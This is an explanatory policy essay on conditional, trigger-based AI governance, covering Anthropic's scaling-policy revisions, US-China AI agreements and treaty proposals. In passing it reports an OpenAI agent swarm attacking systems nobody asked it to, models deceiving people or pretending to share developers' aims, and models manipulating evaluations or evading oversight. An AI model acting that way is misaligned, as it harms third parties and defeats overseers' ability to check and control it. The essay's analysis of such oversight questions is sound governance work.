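Several writers have proposed planning of this kind for AI, but mostly in general terms. Nordström described the uncertainty that such planning would have to handle. *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence policy issues for Aotearoa New Zealand* argues for adaptive policymaking in that country. Others have outlined, but not yet built, computer simulations of developers, regulators and users for testing policies.

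Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw directly on climate policy. They want governments to be able to act early and at scale, to revise rules as information arrives, and to choose risk thresholds that suit a technology whose abilities can appear suddenly. They also looked at how four prominent frameworks allow for change: the EU's AI Act, China's interim measures on generative AI, a voluntary American risk framework and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. All four allowed for changes, but none specified what information should lead to one. The AI Act, for example, does not specify what the EU would need to learn before adding a system to its list of high-risk uses.

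Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, since rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail. That seems right for a single regulator, which can use its judgement and be held accountable for it, but it's less convincing for an agreement between rivals. Neither the United States nor China would want its obligations to depend on the other's judgement, so the parties would need to agree in advance which reading triggers which action.

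The comparison with floods breaks down in several places:

| | Thames flood plan | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One lead agency under one government | At least two rival governments |
| Speed | The sea rose 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018 | Training compute has grown four to five times a year |
| Past records | Sea-level data going back to 1911 | A few years of data, on tests that models soon outgrow |
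| Tipping point | Engineers can calculate when a wall is too low | Experts disagree about which capability is too dangerous |
| Response to being watched | The sea does not react | Developers can influence the result |
| Cost of acting alone | Mostly money | Money, and possibly a lead over a rival |

The contrast in the first row is only partial, because the Thames plan also depends on cooperation. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences. Other organisations and landowners maintain the rest, and Rosanes reports doubts inside the agency about whether it can get enough of them to cooperate on the upstream walls. In London, however, an Act of 1879 lets the agency maintain a neglected defence itself and recover the cost from the owner. No international body could do the same with a government's AI controls.

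Speed affects the review cycle most. At the recent rate, the sea rises by 18 millimetres between five-yearly checks. If training compute keeps growing at its present pace, it would increase 1,000- to 3,000-fold in the same period. Reviews also tend to run late. The updated Thames plan was due in 2022 and came out in April 2023. The Environment Agency had scheduled the 15-year review for 2025, and a summary appeared on its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page in August 2026. A delay of a few months hardly matters for an estuary, but a similar delay in reviewing an AI agreement could miss a whole generation of models.

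Fast growth makes a trend easier to detect. Flood planners wait decades because the change is small and the weather varies so much, whereas a quantity that quadruples in a year stands out within months. Governments can also issue a rule much faster than engineers can build a flood barrier. The more serious difficulty in AI is knowing whether an indicator still measures the danger it measured when the parties chose it.

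The parties can also influence the number a trigger depends on, even in flood planning. From 2035 the Environment Agency will stop closing the Thames Barrier for smaller river floods, which will reduce the count of closures without any change in the river. The agency has a good reason, and it plans to arrange other protection for the west London communities affected. But a government that wanted to stay below an AI trigger could make a similar change, for example by redefining which training runs count, and its rivals would find it hard to tell whether its reason was good.

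For the same reason, rivals could not give themselves as much freedom to revise as flood planners have. The Environment Agency can postpone a deadline if the sea rises more slowly than expected, and Londoners have little reason to suspect its motives. In an AI agreement, every review would be a chance to weaken the terms. A partial remedy might be to limit what a review can change, much as the Thames review reopened the dates but left the wall heights alone. An AI agreement could fix the action that follows a trigger and let a review change only the trigger's value, within limits the parties set when they signed.

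## Did AI companies keep their threshold promises?

Several AI companies have promised to apply specific safeguards when their models reach certain capabilities. Each company chose its own thresholds, judges for itself whether a model has crossed one, and can change the terms without anyone else's agreement. Rival governments could not safely allow each other to change terms this freely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acted on the first demanding threshold it reached. It later withdrew a promise to pause at higher thresholds, and less than nine months after that, it announced that it had met a similar threshold.

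### The if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a promise that stated safeguards or limits will apply if an AI model has a stated capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

Karnofsky's main example of an if-then commitment applies if a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that coaching, and must store the model's weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or keep a copy of it.

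The ideal test of whether a model has this ability would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they could produce and release a weapon. That experiment is out of the question, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is probably a poor weapons adviser, but a good score is much weaker evidence that a model could help a novice build a weapon. Karnofsky therefore suggested a buffer, with safeguards required once tests show that the capability is near. Flood planners leave the same kind of gap between a trigger and a tipping point, but unlike AI developers, they can calculate how wide it should be.

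A threshold promise, like a flood plan with triggers, can suit people who disagree about the future, because those who think models will never become dangerous expect it to require little more than some testing. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies pledged to establish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in 2025. Each company would write its own framework, so the pledge created no common threshold.

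### The first frameworks

The three best-known frameworks differed in how strictly they tied each threshold to a required response. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It could release a model only if the rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

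Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter security and safeguards at each higher level. In 2024 Karnofsky described the policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment as needed.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser because it had signposts and triggers but no fixed action for each. It named "critical capability levels" and listed possible safeguards, but the company would decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level. If a model reached a warning level too early, Google would put it on hold or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests.

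Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still found clear internal triggers at all three companies and firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacked the required safeguards. For Anthropic, this was already partly out of date when the paper appeared in March 2026, because the company had rewritten its policy in February. Anthropic has logged every revision since 2023, so readers can follow one set of promises from beginning to end.

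### The threshold Anthropic acted on

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. No test had shown that a model could give such people enough help to do this. When announcing the later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models become available before such trials finish.

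The safeguards came into force because, since October 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold, so doubt was a reason to act. If the policy had required proof of danger, the same evidence would not have triggered the safeguards. Negotiators would need to specify who bears the burden of proof in the text of an agreement, because a government with a national champion to protect is likely to treat doubt as a reason not to act.

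The most detailed inside account is Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy and led its redesign, so he is hardly neutral, but he reports much that is unflattering. He believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a common goal.

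Security went less smoothly. Staff disagreed about whether the standard required protection even against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights. In the same month that it activated the standard, Anthropic amended it to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. That argument is reasonable, but a company that defines a standard while trying to meet it can usually find a reasonable argument for narrowing it.

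Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report. Classifiers are separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers, and they are central to ASL-3. An announcement that safeguards are active is therefore weak evidence that they are all working.

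### Missed rules and rewritten rules

Anthropic had already missed some of its own requirements in the policy's first year. Its log of updates lists four lapses (Anthropic, 2026). The company finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It also replaced the specified autonomy tests with others, tested without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design the tests in one area to establish a required sixfold buffer. The company judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for the models of 2024.

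After missing the three-month deadline, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement, because the science of testing could not support so precise a figure. Both changes may well have been right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is learning from experience or lowering its standards to ones it can meet.

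Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a changelog, and the changes went in both directions:

| Date | Looser | Stricter or clearer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | New threshold for models that significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
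| May 2025 | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause until safeguards are ready | Public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| April 2026 | | Clearer threshold for AI research; an oversight trust can ask for outside review |
| July 2026 | Fewer employees must receive fully unredacted risk reports | Company must disclose each time it redacts a public report |

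A ratchet, a rule that lets commitments become stricter but not weaker, would have blocked the changes in the middle column. It would also have kept the trigger for self-copying models, which Anthropic had chosen as a placeholder while it worked out what the real threats were. By 2024 the company believed that self-copying ability at the level it had specified didn't require ASL-3. Early thresholds are partly guesses, and a strict ratchet would prevent companies from loosening those that turn out to be wrong.

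### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy or store a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. But one version from that period allowed Anthropic, if the safeguards weren't ready, to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. Anthropic could also revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments.

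In its rewrite of 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest measures are now mostly in the second group, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Semafor reported this as the end of a pledge to pause. Karnofsky instead says that the old policy had given people the impression that Anthropic had promised to pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. His own description of 2024 suggests that the impression was natural.

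Anthropic's main public argument for the change is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the cautious one loses its influence. The higher levels also looked unattainable because they would have required protecting model weights from the most capable states, and a RAND report that Anthropic cites calls the highest standard of such security "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the protections ready by then without a pause or something close to it.

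Karnofsky also gives a reason that matters more for treaties. Staff knew that if they declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, the company alone would have to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capability or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

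It is hard for outsiders to check whether companies kept these promises, because judging whether a model has crossed a threshold has become so subjective. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the decision relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Later that month it argued in a report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

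*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, narrowly sides with Anthropic. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

### When a rival's behaviour changes the rule

Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with promises that depend on competitors. The new promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument,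 it will match or exceed their standard, and delay if necessary.

The two conditions don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic can still pause in that case, but it hasn't promised to. If it goes ahead despite high risk across the industry because it believes its own models add little to that risk, it must publish its reasoning and get approval from its board and oversight trust.

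Clauses like this have existed as long as the frameworks have. In 2023 METR suggested that a developer might continue past its own limits if rivals' models posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. But the developer would have had to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Mengesha notes that a later Anthropic provision allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them, and objects that this relaxes a commitment without reducing any risk. If several companies adopted such a provision, one reckless release could lead all of them to lower their safeguards.

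### A threshold met in a prospectus

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. In the policy's example, AI systems would normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both extra computing power and better algorithms, so doubling the pace would mean two years of progress in one, or about an 81-fold improvement.

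Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again on 8 July. Under the July version, progress that is no faster than before does not count, even if it would have slowed sharply without help from AI. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a process that feeds on itself.

In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible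 that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so deciding whether the models had crossed the threshold required judgement.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market flotation that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and METR could not publish some of the forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them.

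The consequences are modest compared with a pause. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, to pursue ambitious security research, and to test its models' behaviour more systematically. It also planned to make its internal search for jailbreaks better than the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them, and did so by October, ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It must get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. It has no duty to slow down unless one of the competitor clauses applies, though its chief executive now wants legislation to pace the whole industry (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

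Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty was no longer unreasonably penalised. The November declaration fits his prediction. Anthropic also acted on a forecast, as the Thames planners did, without waiting for results that would arrive late. But companies face legal liability for misleading statements in a prospectus, which may explain the candour just as well. And by the time the trigger took effect, Anthropic had already removed most of the measures tied to it.

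### Promises nobody made in 2020

Some critics apply a broader test, which they call retroactive if-then commitments. They ask what a sensible person in 2020 would have promised to treat as a reason to halt AI work. One likely answer is a model that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' aims. Researchers have since seen models do this, or something close to it, and development has continued. The critics conclude that companies should pause, as if they had made that promise, until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and developers put them in place.

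The argument has some merit because people get used to each new capability as it arrives, so a threshold that once sounded alarming can pass with little notice, and a log of revisions may not show this. But anyone writing a promise in hindsight can choose a threshold that AI has already crossed. People in 2020 also had little idea what deception by a model would look like in practice, or how much harm it would do at first. Anthropic's decision to drop its trigger for self-copying models could support either side, since the company may have corrected a poor guess or may have become less worried about something that had come closer. If companies record why they chose a threshold, later readers can check whether those reasons have changed or whether people have only become more comfortable with the capability.

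### When the author is also the judge

A company's promise covers only that company, even if it is kept. Mengesha points out that the frameworks' triggers are internal and divided by type of hazard, so they don't cover, for example, a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself. In a crisis, companies and governments might have to discuss their responses for the first time, without knowing how the others make decisions. Mengesha blames incentives, because everybody benefits from preparation but the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity.

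The proposed remedy is a public registry of responses. An authority would publish scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file the threshold at which they would act, the action they would take and the resources they had set aside for it. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they did nothing. But somebody would have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and a company with money at stake would have even more reason to argue that it had not.

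Most of the detailed evidence here comes from Anthropic, and OpenAI or Google DeepMind might behave differently. Much like the Environment Agency on the Thames, Anthropic acted on its trigger when the response was affordable and within its power, and rewrote its promise when the response was neither.

An agreement between governments would remove some of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its threshold commitments. If every leading developer had to stop at the same threshold, stopping would not give a less careful rival the lead, and governments could provide some of the security that a company can't build alone. Governments would still face doubt about whether a model had crossed the threshold, and those with the most to lose would press them to say it hadn't. So neither the developer nor the government that backs it should make the final decision on whether the trigger has been met, or be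 able to reword the trigger alone once a model comes close.

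## What have governments agreed, and what has been proposed?

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI incidents and to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. Six American companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and six other countries had signed a declaration in Paris. None of these commitments includes a capability level or an event that would oblige anyone to limit AI development. Such obligations exist only in proposals, some of which have no numerical threshold yet.

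### The agreements so far

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington for three days in late September. Afterwards the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House described a looser dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with a follow-up exchange in November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei calls the arrangement an incident reporting hotline. A hotline would require more than a dialogue, because it needs somebody on duty and a shared idea of what counts as an incident. As announced, neither version obliges a government to limit anything after an incident.

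The two governments also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it. This will make treaties harder to draft, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. A treaty banning such AI would now need a different name for it or a very careful definition.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Until they do, neither can check whether the other is complying. The understanding applies regardless of what AI can do, so it needs no trigger.

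The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of promises by companies, and China has no part in it. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Trump published it on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", but Basu mentions no capability level at which a company would have to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. The outside evaluators may turn out to be the useful part,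 since a later treaty would need people who already know how to make measurements inside these companies.

The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, but he set no threshold for AI, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline is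 very ambitious, given that the Kigali Amendment took more than two years just to enter into force after governments had adopted it.

Of these, the US-China channel is probably the most useful for a trigger-based agreement. It is the sort of hedging action RAND's planners recommended, one that is easy to set up before it is needed. The two governments could turn it into a small trigger by defining a reportable incident and a deadline. For example, each might have to notify the other within 72 hours if a model developed on its territory attacked outside systems without instructions. Notification takes little effort and needs only one agency, like the triggers that have worked on the Thames.

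### Objections to a slowdown

Trump objects that the United States is in a race. In September he played down any need to slow down, telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) on 2 October, less than a week after Xi flew home.

Xi sounded more willing. At the summit he said that AI development must always be "under human control", though a government can believe that and still develop AI as fast as it can. The US government was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies at about the time of the Shenzhen meeting. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

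The heads of American AI companies share some of Trump's worry. When Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman, who slowed OpenAI's development the same month, wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a partial answer to the race objection. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill (train their own models on) and weaker algorithms and models to steal, so a limit in one country would slow the other too. The-size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, an empirical question on which the two camps in Washington seem to disagree. Each month of American restraint would shorten the American lead by about a month if most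 of China's progress is home-grown, and by much less if most of it is copied.

### Calls for a slower pace

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Having these tools ready would shorten the lead time for a slowdown, but the signatories don't specify when anyone should use them.

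*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the phrase and defined pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Pacing does not mean halting training. Two developments persuaded Amodei that it had become necessary. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

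The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and with attention to how hard compliance is to verify.

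Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and evaluators have since started work there. None of the steps has a trigger. Amodei doesn't insist on taking them in order, so completing one doesn't oblige anyone to begin the next. There is an implied condition that a company should wait if its safeguards aren't ready, but this is close to what Anthropic's policy required before the company rewrote it.

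In November Amodei suggested five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself in a continuing loop), and pacing the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants Washington not to loosen export controls while it pursues coordination with China. The speed limit is the most novel principle because it would apply to a rate of change, whereas most thresholds apply to a level. Rates are harder to measure, as the uncertainty over Anthropic's factor of 1.97 showed.

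Lawyers have also begun to respond. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) treat AI company leaders' warnings as grounds for urgent international legal work on AI.

### Proposals that wait for a sign

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier treaty ideas and proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers who want to train a model with more than a set amount of compute would have to accept audits of the model and of their own information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the auditors found the risk unacceptable.

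Compute is a poor measure of danger but easy to state in a treaty, so it is sensible to use it only to decide which models get a close look. The decision to stop a training run then depends on a judgement made with much better information. But the parties would fight over that judgement, because "unacceptable" is open to interpretation and a government with a leading company will interpret it in that company's favour. China was also not a founding member of the network of institutes in November 2024, and it would be very unlikely to let a body it hadn't joined stop a Chinese training run.

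*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) comes closest to the planning method behind adaptive pathways. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow, used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Wagman thinks it is a mistake to negotiate how fast AI should move. The U.S. and China disagree about surveillance, censorship and military use, and they won't settle those disputes soon. But neither gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or help someone cause a biological disaster. They could therefore agree on which signs would mean that such a capability was near and what would happen then.

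Wagman suggests these indicators:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI does on its own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute or chips
- development practices that leave people much less able to see what autonomous systems are doing

Under Wagman's proposal, if the agreed indicators show a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause before the capability arrives. This accounts for lead time, which many calls for "red lines" overlook. A rule that applies only once a model has replicated itself may take effect too late to matter.

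However, these are signposts and not yet triggers. "Rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" have to become numbers before a government can be in breach, and the main condition compares the advance of capability with the progress of safeguards, which nobody measures on a common scale. Negotiators could agree on Wagman's list quickly and then spend years on the threshold values. That would still be more useful than spending years arguing about whether AI is dangerous, because the United States and China would at least be discussing the same five signposts.

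Wagman accepts that Amodei's embedded evaluators could supply part of the evidence for verification, but points out that they solve the problem of verification inside a company, while each government also needs to know what is happening in the other country. Wagman aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is the rational choice, and doesn't expect verification to be perfect.

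### A proposal that sets limits at once

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a fifteen-article draft treaty in November 2025. Most of its limits would apply as soon as the treaty took effect. According to MIRI's *Summary*, training runs above 10²² operations would need monitoring, and those above 10²⁴ would be illegal. For post-training, the further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, starting with GPT-4. The 10²⁴ limit is less than a tenth of the compute used to train any of those models, so ordinary frontier training would have to stop immediately.

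MIRI's proposal would control hardware because software is hard to monitor. Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth very roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. A new technical body would track the chips and inspect the sites. Each monitored training run would also need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the body could pause it if the results were alarming. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would sit above the technical body and decide by unanimity.

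This structure includes conditional rules, but they deal with smaller matters than whether to restrain frontier AI. The technical body can test new models and update the thresholds, subject to a veto by the council. In an emergency, its director-general can change key thresholds for up to 30 days, after which the changes need the council's approval. The council has two members and both must agree, so either Washington or Beijing could let an emergency limit lapse.

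The thresholds would have to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, then by the first review conference, three years after signing, 10²⁴ operations would do what about 2.7 × 10²⁵ did at the start, a scale comparable to that of the 30 models the ban was meant to exclude. MIRI anticipates this and would also restrict research that makes AI training much more efficient. That restriction is among the most intrusive parts of the draft and perhaps the hardest to enforce.

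MIRI opposes waiting for a sign because it thinks catastrophe is so likely. In the hypothetical example at the start, where the sign misses a quarter of real dangers, acting now is better for anyone who puts the probability of danger above about 31%, and MIRI's estimate is far higher. Anyone who accepts that estimate should find a trigger reckless. But a reader who puts the danger at 5% should find the draft absurd, so it is unlikely to attract people who disagree about the odds, as conditional agreements were supposed to do.

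MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign the draft from a standing start, and it sketches a gradual route:

1. The two countries jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each starts tracking AI chips and research at home, and they begin to share limited information.
2. Senior officials set up secure channels. The governments disclose what their most consequential systems can do and notify each other before major training runs.
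3. They negotiate verifiable limits on training, test the verification methods together and turn the result into a treaty that others can join.

The September channel looks like one piece of the second stage. But no measurement is set to trigger the move from one stage to the next. MIRI expects the push to come from a crisis or near miss, public pressure, or policymakers who have come to appreciate the danger. The route is a pathway whose switching points depend on political will, and flood planners adopted triggers partly to avoid that dependence.

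### Limits that adjust to what auditors measure

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, has countries coordinate before any of them regulates seriously at home. In its later proposals for the United States, the group suggests that starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad may be better. It believes the US government could impose a simple version of these rules today with almost no preparation.

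That simple version is a temporary pause, meant as a stopgap. The more developed option allocates compute. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Third-party auditors with extensive access would check the shares. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with few exceptions, so the auditors would not have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety, which is often unclear. A company that counted capability research as safety research would pay for all of it and share the findings with its competitors. The group still assumes that some capability research would be done this way, worth about another 5% of compute.

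Meanwhile the government would measure capabilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and adjust the shares accordingly. If models improved too fast, the 70% might become 73%, leaving only 2% for making them more capable. An advantage of this gradual adjustment over a pause at a threshold is that small disagreements about the measurement would lead only to small disagreements about the obligation, so nobody would need to fight over whether a company stood at 1.97 or 2. Rivals, though, would need a formula for the adjustments, or they would have to negotiate each one.

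The group modelled what happens if the shares apply once companies have fully automated their coding, so that milestone could serve as the starting trigger. It would also consider a different rule, under which companies may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule hardly needs a trigger, because it restricts companies little while progress is slow and a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, but much more if AI starts to improve itself rapidly and older models fall far behind. People who doubt that such an acceleration will happen can accept the rule for the same reason they can accept a threshold promise, and no committee has to announce that the acceleration has begun. Auditors would still have to recognise when somebody is using AI for AI research, which the group thinks is feasible after some trial and error.

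The group considers a cap on risk the ideal option. Several independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance that its operations lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The illustrative limit is about 1% per company per month. If the risks are independent, three companies at that limit would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. The group gives the same total risk for a regime that keeps the United States ahead of China, and supposes 75% at full speed. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

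The United States could also tighten the cap if China introduced similar rules, or relax it if China accelerated its AI development. The group concedes that the whole proposal depends on subjective estimates that companies would press the assessors to lower. A government could also use those estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be much harder with a compute share that applied equally to every company.

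### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | If | Then | Who decides | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A training run passes a compute threshold, and audits find unacceptable risk | Audits first, then a pause | AI safety institutes | The institutes, through audits |
| Wagman | Agreed indicators show danger approaching faster than safeguards | Specified development steps slow or pause | Governments, by fixing indicators and steps in advance | Evaluators inside companies for part of it |
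| MIRI | No condition for the main limits | Bans on large training runs and some research from the start | US and China unanimously, with a technical body | The technical body, inspectors and national intelligence |
| AI Futures Project (compute shares) | Measured capability rises too fast | Less compute for improving models | US government at first | Third-party auditors |
| Amodei | Safeguards are not ready, with no fixed threshold | Companies take more time | Companies, later legislators | Embedded evaluators |

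Only the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and Wagman's plan fully qualify as trigger-based agreements between states. The compute shares have a trigger for tightening, but they began as a proposal for one country. Amodei mostly proposes a method of verification, and MIRI's draft would impose limits first and revise them later.

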